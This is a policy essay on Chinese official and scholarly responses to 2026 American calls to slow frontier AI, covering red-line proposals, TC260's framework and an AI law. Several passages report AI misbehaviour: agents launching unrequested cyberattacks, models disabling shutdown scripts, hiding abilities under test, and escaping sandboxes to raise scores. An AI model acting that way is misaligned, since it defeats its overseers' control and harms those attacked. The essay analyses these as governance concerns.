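More official statements support the premise about growth, although they usually refer to developing countries in general. In July 2026 Jia Guide, China's permanent representative to the United Nations in Geneva, told a UN meeting on AI governance that China was helping countries share the benefits of AI and hoped to bridge "AI divides", Chen reports. Jia is a diplomat, and he was arguing for building up capacity, not discussing a cap. Extending his reasoning to a cap would start from the fact that China's income per person is still only about a sixth of the American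 level at market exchange rates. If AI raises productivity, the United States would forgo some additional wealth under a cap, while China could lose part of its chance to catch up.

This objection is much stronger against a cap on a country's total compute than against a cap on training runs, because the latter would leave most of China's chips free for other work.

### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

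On 12 September Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). A few days earlier the researcher Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. More than 1,000 AI workers had petitioned the American government for regulation, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026).

Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

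The remedy in the essay is milder than a pause. Companies would continue to train models but take enough time to make them safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress", with help from governments where the law gets in the way.
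3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as this is possible and with attention to the difficulty of verification.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed and promised to admit independent evaluators too. Elon Musk, head of xAI, replied "Dario is right" (Day, 2026, *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown*).

Amodei wrote in the essay that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". In a passage that Bauschard (2026) quotes in *The Race to What?*, he warned that a Chinese lead would be a "grave danger for the United States and the world". He argued that projects associated with the Communist Party would take risks that American companies were carefully preventing. Even if nothing went wrong, he wrote, those projects could "militarily dominate democracies", for example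 with AI-driven drones.

Amodei therefore set a limit on the slowdown. As Bauschard summarises it, companies in democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over the Chinese projects. A Reuters report quoted by Chen has a stricter version, in which any slowdown must preserve the lead. Only the first version would let China draw level with American companies. On either reading, a bigger lead allows more caution, and the essay's other requests would increase the lead. Amodei asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China", Stan reports. He also called for action against distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of another developer's model. In February, Anthropic had accused three Chinese companies of running more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according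 to The Decoder.

The plan thus relies partly on China's weakness. This is the strongest support in the episode for the Chinese suspicion, and it comes from the original text. Yet the essay did not propose a compute cap or any other binding limit on China. The first two steps would slow companies in democracies. The third was an aspiration, and in the meantime Amodei wanted China to have fewer chips.

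### The replies from Beijing

Two days later, on Monday 14 September, Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that all parties should promote "open and inclusive" AI development for everyone's benefit. He said "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper sound global governance. Associated Press' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) also attributes the reply to the foreign ministry, while Stan attributes it to the commerce ministry. Both ministries may have spoken, but the foreign ministry's statement is better documented. In the published remarks, Guo objected to hostility towards China and did not argue that slower development would keep China behind.

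That same weekend, China's minister of state security published an essay on six principal risks of AI, including a threat to the security of the country's political regime, according to Rao's *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (2026). So Guo's answer shouldn't be read as a claim that the technology is harmless.

The freeze argument appeared in Global Times, a state media outlet that ran several articles on the subject that week. Most of the people quoted in them are scholars or industry analysts with no authority to speak for the government. Ma Jihua, a telecommunications analyst, was the bluntest, saying that when it gets harder to stay ahead, "you want everyone else to slow down". Ma also predicted that no company would actually slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Both remarks are in Qi's *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium'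 is not real conflict* (2026).

Li Yong, a researcher at the China Association of International Trade, called the safety warnings a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not brought them an overwhelming edge. Zhou Mi, of a research academy under the commerce ministry, blamed American zero-sum thinking, the assumption that whichever country gets ahead will push the others down. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), written by the newspaper's own staff, alleged an "ulterior motive" of keeping market dominance. Its evidence was that the same companies were expanding their computing power, releasing new models, preparing to sell shares and trying to influence the rules.

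American politicians had made these suspicions more plausible. When asked whether the industry should slow down, President Trump replied that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way. The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, ruled out a moratorium on the grounds that the country would lose its edge. Qi's article concludes that the executives who wanted to slow down and the politicians who refused had the same aim, containing China. This is partly right, because both wanted the United States to stay ahead. But they disagreed about whether to slow American companies, a choice that greatly affects how quickly China could catch up.

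The Global Times case also has inconsistencies. If no company will slow down, a slowdown cannot freeze the gap between the two countries. To explain American anxiety, Qi cites a Stanford report that puts the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at just 2.7 per cent, and a freeze at that distance would leave China almost level. The freeze argument needs a large gap, and to find one its supporters have to look at chips, where Chinese state media are less inclined to publicise weakness.

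Ma's prediction now looks wrong. At the end of November Amodei disclosed a short delay at Anthropic, which had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and clean up its training data, according to Faisal's *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (2026). Altman wrote that OpenAI had also slowed its internal work "at a real competitive cost".

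Some people outside China also doubted the role of China in the argument. A Guardian headline that month read *China bogeyman looms large over American firms' AI doomsday scenario* (2026). Bauschard, who agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, thinks an overwhelming American lead could convince leaders in Beijing that they had little time left to act. They might then move against Taiwan, or try to disrupt American AI, before the advantage became permanent. If that is right, a plan that depends on widening the lead is itself dangerous.

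### "Development is paramount"

Amodei and Altman revived the debate on 30 November by publishing new essays. On 2 December, a panel of senior Chinese AI experts responded to them at the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum. Tsinghua University and the National University of Singapore co-hosted the event, which took place on the campus of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. The South China Morning Post reported the discussion the next day, and *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Faisal and Kanchwala, 2026) relays its account.

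Gao Wen directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI. He said that "development is paramount" and that China should not hold AI back "simply because of one concern or another". He wanted regulators to concentrate on making systems trustworthy, and to restrict only those that could go beyond their original design or change their own objectives.

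The remark by Gao, an adviser, is the clearest recent statement of the development-first stance by someone close to policy, but it is weaker evidence for the freeze argument. In the published accounts, Gao doesn't mention the American lead or export controls, and the reason for rejecting a slowdown would apply equally if China were ahead. Gao also thought that cooperation would speed up progress and that conflict would hurt both countries. The exception Gao made for systems that rewrite their own goals overlaps with Amodei's concerns.

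Another speaker, Gong Ke, who heads the Chinese Institute for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Strategies, came closer to September's suspicions. He objected to letting American executives decide the pace of AI, arguing that evidence and market forces should set it, not powerful people with vested interests. Xue Lan of Tsinghua, who moderated, was more cautious than either speaker and warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits they have set for it.

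The coverage of both episodes contains no reply from the NDRC, MIIT or MOST.

### What supporters of a slowdown reply

Amodei does not deny wanting to keep China behind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), the third step has become coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not be the first to build it. A few days later, Amodei conditionally supported a global pause. The essay also praises the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

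Defenders of this position argue that a lead makes safety possible. A company with a rival close behind has to choose between taking care and staying ahead, and a year's lead would let it do both. Amodei believes that an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the danger. An AI system that escaped control would not be confined to one country, so on this view China gains from American caution even if it never catches up.

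This case is coherent to an American reader but weak as an answer to Beijing, because China would have to accept a permanent disadvantage in return for a safety benefit it cannot check. Chinese officials would also have to trust the leading country to use its lead with restraint, after Anthropic had advised Washington to use that lead to shape the world's rules.

A better reply is that the slowdown in the September plan would, by itself, narrow the gap with China rather than freeze it. The plan's first two steps apply only to companies in democratic countries, so if those companies slow down and Chinese ones do not, China catches up faster. Qi reports that Amodei told CBS News this was the "toughest dilemma" in the proposal. The parts of the plan that would hold China back are the controls on chips, equipment and distillation, and Amodei would want those whether or not anyone slowed down.

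Supporters of a real international ceiling also answer that the same limit would apply to everyone. Under the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, American companies would have to give up the enormous training runs that they can afford and their Chinese competitors mostly cannot. That is hard to describe as a scheme for American dominance, although the United States would keep its larger stock of chips.

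Salib argues that China will reject any deal that makes it permanently second, so the terms have to be mutual, and that the United States should use the threat of "throttling" to get China to negotiate. Mutual terms would concede what Xin Qiang asked for, but the threat would probably remind Chinese officials of the October 2022 export controls. Dropping the threat could also be a concession, if the United States were prepared to do so. Amodei's plan offers no such trade, because the export controls would stay in place however the safety talks went.

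## The case made in China for binding red lines

Some of China's leading computer scientists have signed calls for binding prohibitions on AI, and one call is stricter than anything Amodei proposed in September 2026. They wrote most of these calls with Western colleagues and said little about which country is ahead. They fear a system that people can no longer stop, and expect the damage from one to spread far beyond the country that built it.

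### The reasoning

Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. In 2023 he started the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) with two Western scientists and Zhang Ya-Qin, a Tsinghua colleague and former president of the technology company Baidu. The participants' premise is that losing control of AI would harm every country. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from their third meeting, in Venice, warns of "catastrophic outcomes for all of humanity". The premise is most convincing for the worst case. A smaller accident, such as the intrusion at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, harms particular victims and does not affect most countries.

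A country that is behind in AI gains nothing from a disaster caused by the leading country if everyone would suffer. For China, this may be the most important step in the argument. American companies will probably reach the most dangerous abilities first, so a prohibition would bind them first, and China has few other ways to make them careful. The Venice signatories did not make the argument in these terms, but they did ask governments to treat safety as a field of cooperation "distinct from broader geostrategic competition".

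Supporters of red lines also believe that safety protects development, and state media broadly agree. After Xi Jinping spoke about AI in Shanghai in July 2026, a Xinhua commentary compared the technology to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily, and denied that making it trustworthy meant shackling it. Xinhua was defending regulation in general, though, and did not call for any bans.

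Brian Tse runs Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise that works on AI safety. According to Concordia AI, Tse argued at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit that countries should agree in advance on the risks they will not tolerate, because nobody knows how fast AI will advance and the stakes are very high. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is unlikely could still accept this argument.

### What the scientists signed

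The first dialogue took place at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, in October 2023. Its participants wrote that AI may pose "an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". They asked governments to register models above a certain level of capability and to monitor large data centres. They also wanted red lines that would automatically require operators to shut down any system that crossed one, along with every copy, at once. CHAI, the Berkeley research centre that helped to organise the event, published the full text in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023).

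The group drew up its own red lines in Beijing in March 2024. According to IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should:

- be able to copy or improve itself, or create systems of similar or greater ability, without explicit human approval and assistance;
- take actions that unduly increase its power and influence;
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction;
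- be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

Several of these red lines forbid an ability, so a model that could carry out a ruinous cyberattack by itself would cross one even if it never launched such an attack.

The day after finishing the text, the scientists presented it to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, published by the safety group FAR.AI. This account of a private meeting comes from the scientists' side and does not name the officials.

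When the dialogue met in Shanghai in July 2025, the participants wrote that some systems already showed "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". They called for "Global Verifiable Red Lines" on what AI must never do, with an international body to coordinate standards and checks, IDAIS reports. The London Declaration of 2026 turned to more immediate threats, predicting that groups with very little technical skill will acquire some of a state's cyberattack capabilities within a year and that biological misuse will soon follow. It lists loss of control among the challenges further ahead, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

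The strictest text with Chinese signatures, the *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), came from outside the dialogues. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, released it on 22 October 2025. It calls for a conditional "prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The institute lists Yao as a signatory, along with Peng Zhang, an AI company executive who may be the head of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* also names Zhang Ya-Qin as a signatory.

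| Text | Main demand | Signatories at Chinese institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley, October 2023 | Shut down any system that crosses a red line | Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi, Zhang HongJiang |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Five red lines | The same four, with Fu Ying, Xue Lan, Huang Tiejun, Wang Zhongyuan, Yang Yaodong, Zhang Peng, Li Hang, Tian Tian, Tian Suning |
| Venice, September 2024 | An international regime to prevent models that could cause a global catastrophe | Yao, Fu Ying, Xue Lan, Zeng Yi, Zhang HongJiang, Wang Zhongyuan, Yang Yaodong, Tang Jie, He Tianxing, Lu Chaochao, Yang Chao |
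| Shanghai, July 2025 | Red lines that outsiders can verify | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Fu Ying, Xue Lan, Wei Kai, Hu Naying, Xu Wei, Zhu Yibo, Gao Qiqi, Tian Tian, He Tianxing, Brian Tse, Lu Chaochao, Fu Jie, Pan Xudong |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | A ban on developing superintelligence | Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, among others |
| London, 2026 | Joint action against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse | Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, among others |

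These people signed as individuals, but some are influential. Fu Ying is a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, and Xue Lan is an important outside adviser to the State Council, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Fu, Xue and Yao all help to lead the association that serves as China's AI safety institute. The Beijing signatories included the head of Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance, so the view has had some support in industry.

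The signatories with the closest ties to the three ministries are Wei Kai and Hu Naying, who signed the Shanghai statement. Both work at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, MIIT's research institute, where Wei directs the work on AI. Their signatures show that people whose job is to help MIIT can publicly support verifiable red lines. The signatures do not commit MIIT, and IDAIS's lists of signatories include no ministry.

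In 2023 Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, signed the open letter that asked laboratories to pause giant AI experiments, and told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published the draft treaty. Zeng also supports the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an international appeal. In a paper on existential risk, Zeng, Guan and colleagues argue that red lines should constrain the people and organisations behind advanced AI as well as the systems.

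### How close a red line comes to a ceiling

The Ditchley, Beijing and Venice participants did not ask for a compute cap. The Beijing and Venice proposals that mention compute concern reporting. The Beijing text lists computing power as one possible trigger for registering a model or a training run with the government, and the scientists in Venice hoped that states would one day be able to check each other's declarations of large training runs. The superintelligence statement would limit capability and gives no figure for compute, so Yao and Zhang did not endorse the cap that Scher and colleagues propose when they signed it.

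Yet the red lines could work as a ceiling because the burden of proof would fall on developers. The Beijing signatories would have them show convincingly that a system will not cross a line, for instance by rigorous tests or mathematical proof. The Ditchley text requires such a demonstration during training for the most advanced models, and to the regulator's satisfaction. But in Venice the scientists admitted that "we have not yet developed the necessary science" to control such systems. If developers cannot produce the proof, a strict regulator would have to stop them, however much compute they were using.

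Under the Venice text, models below an "early-warning threshold" of capability would need only limited testing. Nearly all the small, specialised models that MIIT wants in steel mills and shipyards would fall below that threshold, but companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, which the national AI fund has backed, would face more extensive testing.

### Warnings from officials

Chinese officials have used some of the scientists' language but have not asked for the same prohibitions. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang warned that "reckless competition among countries" in AI would lead to a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. MIRI reports that Ding offered to help write "robust rules" under the United Nations, so that AI would be Ali Baba's treasure cave and not Pandora's box.

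Ding oversees the NDRC and chairs the Party commission that MOST serves, so these words matter more to the ministries than any scientist's signature. But the passages MIRI quotes are vague. In them, Ding does not name an act that AI must never perform or a level it must not pass, and "robust rules" could mean testing standards. MIRI wants a halt to the race and selected the quotations to show that China might cooperate, so the memo would probably have included any stronger statement in the speech.

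The national AI Safety Governance Framework is much more specific about loss of control. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, develops it under the CAC's guidance. In the first version, in September 2024, the committee wrote that it could not rule out a future AI acquiring resources, replicating itself and seeking power. Version 2.0 added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and a new principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control", according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). An expert commentary on the CAC's website later explained that the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival. Lin (2025), in *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*, notes that companies and research organisations helped draft version 2.0, which came out on 15 September 2025.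 Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, saw version 2.0 as a sign of growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models.

新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026. The foreign ministry responded to Amodei's essay the same day. In the preface to *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the committee warns that AI is already showing signs of recursive self-improvement and that its speed and direction may escape human control. This was also Amodei's first reason for slowing down. The committee also cites industry reports of models that refused to shut down and disabled the shutdown script, models that hid their abilities when they recognised a test, and models that broke out of isolation and into real systems to get better scores.

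The committee draws a milder conclusion than the scientists do. Its principles make promoting AI innovation the "first priority". On catastrophic risks, it promises to "actively research" norms that countries could agree on, which suggests it has none to propose yet. It wants to grade risks partly by how intelligent a system is. A regulator could one day turn such a grade into a threshold, but the principles do not set one. The committee also lists the use of export controls by "individual countries" to cut off chips and software as a security risk, so *anquan* again covers supply disruptions as well as AI escaping human control.

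The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published the essay on six risks a day earlier in the magazine *Zhongguo Wangxin* (中国网信). The published summary lists threats to political security, more powerful cyberattacks, espionage and data leaks, technological monopoly, strain on social governance, and changes in warfare. It does not list loss of control. The political risk is mainly from hostile forces using deepfakes and automated accounts to spread rumours. On monopoly, Chen accuses certain countries of using their lead in models and computing power to restrict others in the name of national security, which is close to the freeze argument.

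The essay is poor evidence that the security ministry wants a limit on AI development. The minister calls for a domestic system to prevent and control risks, and describes innovation as the "primary driving force" and security as the "baseline requirement" (translated by Cowhig, 2026). The minister and the scientists come closest to agreeing on cyberattacks. The minister cites Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs that attacks are becoming automated, and Yao and Zhang put this danger first in London. A ban on systems that can attack critical infrastructure by themselves might therefore appeal to Chinese security officials, if they were willing to apply it to Chinese systems too.

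### The development-first answer

Gao Wen's refusal to let particular worries hold AI back is a short answer to these arguments. A fuller answer would begin by noting that the drawbacks of a prohibition are fairly certain, while the catastrophe is a forecast. Supporters of red lines can now cite the incidents in TC260's own framework, which are good evidence that models sometimes evade control. The incidents are much weaker evidence that a model could do so on a scale that threatens everyone, so the scientists have to rely on Tse's argument from precaution for that claim.

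A ministry could also object that the lines are in the wrong place. Some current models, including Chinese ones, may already have crossed the lines drawn in Beijing. The Straits Times reports that in August 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the barriers of a British government test environment. A ban on abilities might force companies to withdraw products that people already use. The Shanghai wording, which concerns what AI must never do, is easier to accept, but inspectors would find it harder to enforce before harm occurs.

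The scientists' proposals on enforcement would worry a Chinese planner most. The Beijing signatories wanted access to global markets to depend on whether a country's rules passed an international audit, as well as measures against the spread of the most dangerous technologies. Both would sound familiar to an official who has dealt with American export controls. The scientists can reply that the audit would also apply to the United States. Dong Ting, a researcher at Tsinghua, argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere should work out checks that do not expose model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or trade secrets. Dong concedes that politics would still affect where the red lines are drawn and whose data the tests use.

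The argument that a follower gains nothing from the leader's disaster gives China a reason to want binding limits on American companies, but little reason to hold back alone, because Chinese restraint would not prevent an American accident. Supporters of red lines can accept this, since they have always asked for rules that bind everyone. Gao's exception for systems that could change their own objectives is fairly close to the Beijing red line against AI that improves itself without human approval. The two sides disagree much more about whether developers should have to stop until they can prove that a system is safe.

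## The case for safety standards without a ceiling on development

Some Chinese officials and scholars accept that AI could do catastrophic harm but do not think developers should have to stop. They want the state to test models, write standards and pass laws at home while development continues. TC260's safety framework already combined a warning about losing control of AI with a promise to put innovation first, and Gao Wen's wish for "trustworthy" systems is consistent with this view. In November 2026 the NDRC and the Party's theory journal each published a version of this position, less than two weeks apart.

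### The *Qiushi* essay

*Qiushi* (求是, "Seeking Truth") is the journal in which the Party's Central Committee explains its thinking to officials. On 16 November 2026 it published an essay signed Qing Yuan, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"). Much of the essay comments on Xi's July speech in Shanghai and covers familiar subjects such as deepfakes, autonomous weapons and the shortage of computing power in poor countries.

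In one much more alarming sentence, Qing Yuan writes that frontier models already show signs of breaking free of human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" (very fast recursive self-improvement) AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and could even threaten human survival.

Qing Yuan argues that the technology being regulated keeps changing. The most advanced agents show signs of continuous self-evolution, and traditional assessments cannot easily predict what they will be able to do. The harm also crosses borders quickly. According to the essay, criminals used AI in 2026 to attack water and electricity systems in several cities around the world, and investigators traced the attacks to more than one country. Flaws in widely used open-source models hurt companies in dozens of countries, and governments' incompatible disclosure rules delayed the response.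 Qing Yuan concludes that no country can cope with these risks alone.

Qing Yuan wants flexible rules that governments adjust as the technology changes, and the essay proposes no common cap, pause or threshold. In Qing Yuan's view, each state should be free to choose a system that suits its circumstances, without having a single regulatory template imposed on it. Industry should have reasonable room to experiment within safety "red lines". Qing Yuan also argues that countries should build trust by first cooperating on less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief.

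The recommendations are much weaker than the diagnosis. If no country can cope alone, it is strange to let each one choose its own rules, unless the red lines serve as a minimum that all of them share. Qing Yuan does not say what the red lines are, who would draw them or what would happen to a developer who crossed one. Starting with disaster relief also takes time, and Qing Yuan complains that international negotiations last for years while AI changes by the day. Qing Yuan defends going slowly by arguing that export controls and exclusive clubs of countries have destroyed so much trust that talks on the hardest subjects would fail if governments tried them first.

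According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Sheehan called the passage on survival the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative a Chinese outlet. The post also raises two doubts: some Chinese readers take *zhineng baofa* (智能爆发), the phrase translated as "intelligence explosion", to mean a looser "intelligence burst", and some people may read the essay as the journal's own view rather than a shift in policy.

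The doubt about translation matters little, because in either translation the sentence goes on to mention unexpected goals and human survival. The doubt about policy is more serious. Qing Yuan's formula of monitoring, early warning and emergency response comes from Xi's speech to the Politburo in April 2025, and TC260 has written about loss of control since 2024. The outlet's rank is new. An official who wants to warn about extinction can now cite the Party's own journal, which probably makes it safer to do so, but the essay gives no ministry a new task.

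### The NDRC and the long wait for an AI law

The NDRC had set out a more practical programme on 3 November, at a press conference about new sources of growth. Wang Ruomeng, the deputy director who also spoke about AI Plus that month, said China would speed up work on a "basic, comprehensive" AI law and write safety standards and ethical norms for the whole life cycle of AI systems, National Business Daily reported.

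Most of the other measures Wang listed would make regulation less burdensome. Officials would periodically review the rules and change outdated ones. Companies would get transition periods, compliance advice and lower compliance costs. The NDRC would support "regulatory sandboxes", in which a company can test a product under supervision with some of the usual rules relaxed, and would plan for what might go wrong. Wang also wanted developers to disclose risks promptly and to report incidents and vulnerabilities on their own initiative, which sounds more like encouragement than a legal duty.

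China still has no national law devoted to AI, as Caixin has pointed out. The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 both included submitting a draft AI law to the National People's Congress, China's legislature. The 2025 plan dropped the draft and included only legislative work on the "healthy development" of AI. The Congress kept AI legislation in its own work plans for 2025 and 2026, but no official draft has appeared, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*.

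Legislators took a smaller step in 2025 by adding an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. Article 20 requires the state to support innovation and to strengthen ethics, risk prevention and supervision, but sets no detailed obligations for companies. In March 2026 the justice minister, He Rong, promised faster research on AI legislation. By May the State Council had put a comprehensive law back on its agenda, as MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026) reports. Wang's announcement in November therefore repeated an existing government commitment.

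In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) offer one explanation for the delay. They argue that Chinese policy has moved in cycles between control and growth since 2017, depending on how the leadership sees China's technological and economic position. When leaders think China is falling behind, they ease regulation. The return of the law in 2026, after two years of strong Chinese models, would fit this pattern, though that year's AI incidents are another possible reason. If Singer and Sheehan are right, China would be more willing to regulate AI if it felt secure about its place in the field, and American efforts to widen the gap could weaken Chinese rules.

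Wang gave no date for the law and did not say which body would enforce it, although the CAC enforces most of the current rules. Scholars have been writing their own drafts, including one from Zhejiang University in October 2026, but the government does not have to use them. The two most important questions for AI safety are also open: whether the law will set a level of ability at which a developer must stop, and whether it will cover models that a company uses only internally.

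Alongside the main law, Wang promised legislation on data, computing power and algorithms. The verb in Chinese is *baozhang* (保障), to guarantee or secure, so the state would be using the law to make sure that developers have enough computing power. A foreign reader could easily mistake this for the start of a compute cap.

The phrase "whole life cycle" is just as open to interpretation. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes a national standard of April 2025 that already runs from the collection of training data to monitoring after release. It covers 31 kinds of risk, in areas such as content, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and reliability. The NDRC could extend standards of this type to every stage of development without requiring developers to check whether a model can help make a biological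 weapon or resist being shut down.

### Su and Jia on the nuclear comparison

Supporters of the middle position prefer many flexible rules to one strict international regime. Su Ruolin and Jia Kai, who both teach at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, make the most developed argument for this in *跨越核技术类比陷阱* (2025) ("Getting past the trap of the nuclear analogy"). They were responding to Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, who wanted to learn from nuclear arms control, and to UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who suggested an AI version of the IAEA in 2023.

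Su and Jia see three main differences between nuclear technology and AI. First, nuclear technology came out of secret laboratories and has a limited number of uses, whereas AI depends on open research and becomes valuable only as it spreads. The environmentalist Denis Hayes argued in the 1970s that nuclear power needs central control and solar power does not, and Su and Jia place AI nearer to solar power. Second, a nuclear inspector knows what the danger is but not where it is, which Su and Jia call "information asymmetry". With AI, neither regulators nor companies know what the dangers will be, which they call "common ignorance". Third, governments control nuclear technology through a centralised system, while AI already has a patchwork of national rules, audits, risk grades and sandboxes, and Su and Jia see little reason to expect these to merge.

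Su and Jia then describe two errors that lead people to overlook these differences. One is the "disruptive technology" error, in which people compare AI with nuclear weapons because each stands out from the other technologies of its time. This is a very thin resemblance. Two students who each come top of their class may be good at entirely different subjects. Su and Jia think the comparison is harmful because it turns AI into a security issue, pushes research into secrecy and weakens the case for open-source models. It also draws money and attention away from other fields, one of which may produce the next breakthrough.

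The "Cold War" error is to treat the rivalry between China and the United States as a repeat of the one between the Soviet Union and the United States. The two Cold War blocs traded very little with each other, whereas the Chinese and American economies depend on each other heavily. Many other governments and companies also matter in AI. Su and Jia cite the American AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025 as a result of Cold War thinking, and DeepSeek as evidence that such a blockade fails. They add that some people make the comparison deliberately, such as American hawks, who use it to build support for a harder line on China.

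The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty restricted countries that had not yet tested a weapon and let the existing nuclear powers keep theirs. Su and Jia argue that if governments expect an AI treaty to do the same, those that are behind will race to catch up before it takes effect. A long public negotiation could therefore speed up the development that a cap was meant to restrain. This argument is related to the one that a cap would freeze China's position, but it concerns the years before a treaty.

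Su and Jia's case is strong against an agency that would try to police AI in general. It is weaker against a limit on the largest training runs, which need huge numbers of scarce chips and so resemble nuclear facilities more than solar panels. They come close to admitting this when they write that controls should apply to the components that allow AI to spread, not to its final form. The high-end chip is an obvious such component, but they do not draw this conclusion, and they doubt that export controls can contain a technology that also relies on algorithms and data.

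Common ignorance can also support the other side, since one could reasonably ask developers to wait until somebody knows what an advanced system will do. Su and Jia prefer to teach governments and the public to live with uncertainty, partly because they think experts have frightened people more than disasters have. They noted in 2025 that AI had not yet had an equivalent of the Cuban missile crisis, which pushed the superpowers towards arms control. It still has not, but the incidents of 2026 make it harder to attribute the fear to a bad analogy.

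### Safety in parallel

Sheehan reaches a similar practical conclusion from the American side in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026). He published it in July, after Trump and Xi met in Beijing and their governments agreed to start a dialogue on AI. He thinks that binding agreements "with real teeth" are probably out of reach for now, and that each country should therefore make its own systems safer for its own security, whatever the other does. He calls this "AI safety in parallel".

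The two governments would still talk. They could warn each other of new threats and compare ways of testing for dangerous abilities, such as finding new pathogens or evading a human operator. Academics and former officials could discuss the less sensitive subjects in unofficial meetings. Advice on testing for an ability could also help the other side build it, and Sheehan would accept a small amount of such help. He thinks the United States should want even an adversary to adopt a technique that made a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable.

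Talking would also show each side how seriously the other takes the problem. Without any information, leaders in both capitals will assume that their rival is ignoring safety to win. Sheehan argues that, even without trust, experienced officials can usually tell in a long technical conversation whether their counterparts have thought hard about a risk, though this does not prove they will act.

Sheehan thinks the Americans should refuse if Chinese officials offer to do more on safety only in return for looser export controls. He argues that a government that makes safety rules as a grudging concession will not do the work properly. Parallel safety removes one source of Chinese suspicion, since it would not require China to give up any computing power or let in inspectors, but it does not address China's complaint about export controls.

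The NDRC's plans fit this approach fairly well. China can introduce a national law, sandboxes and incident reports by itself. Sheehan thinks American officials could learn from China's system of registering and testing models, which he says did not dramatically slow innovation. But Wang wants more international coordination than Sheehan does, with global rules and jointly written standards under a multilateral framework.

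### Risks that cross borders

For some dangers, sharing information is most of the solution. According to Sina Finance, Wang said at the November press conference that several AI safety incidents had occurred around the world in 2026, and that a Chinese model had recently helped in the response to an international emergency. Wang proposed that countries coordinate their vulnerability notices, warnings and emergency responses. This would directly address the late response to flaws in open-source models that Qing Yuan described, without requiring anyone to slow development.

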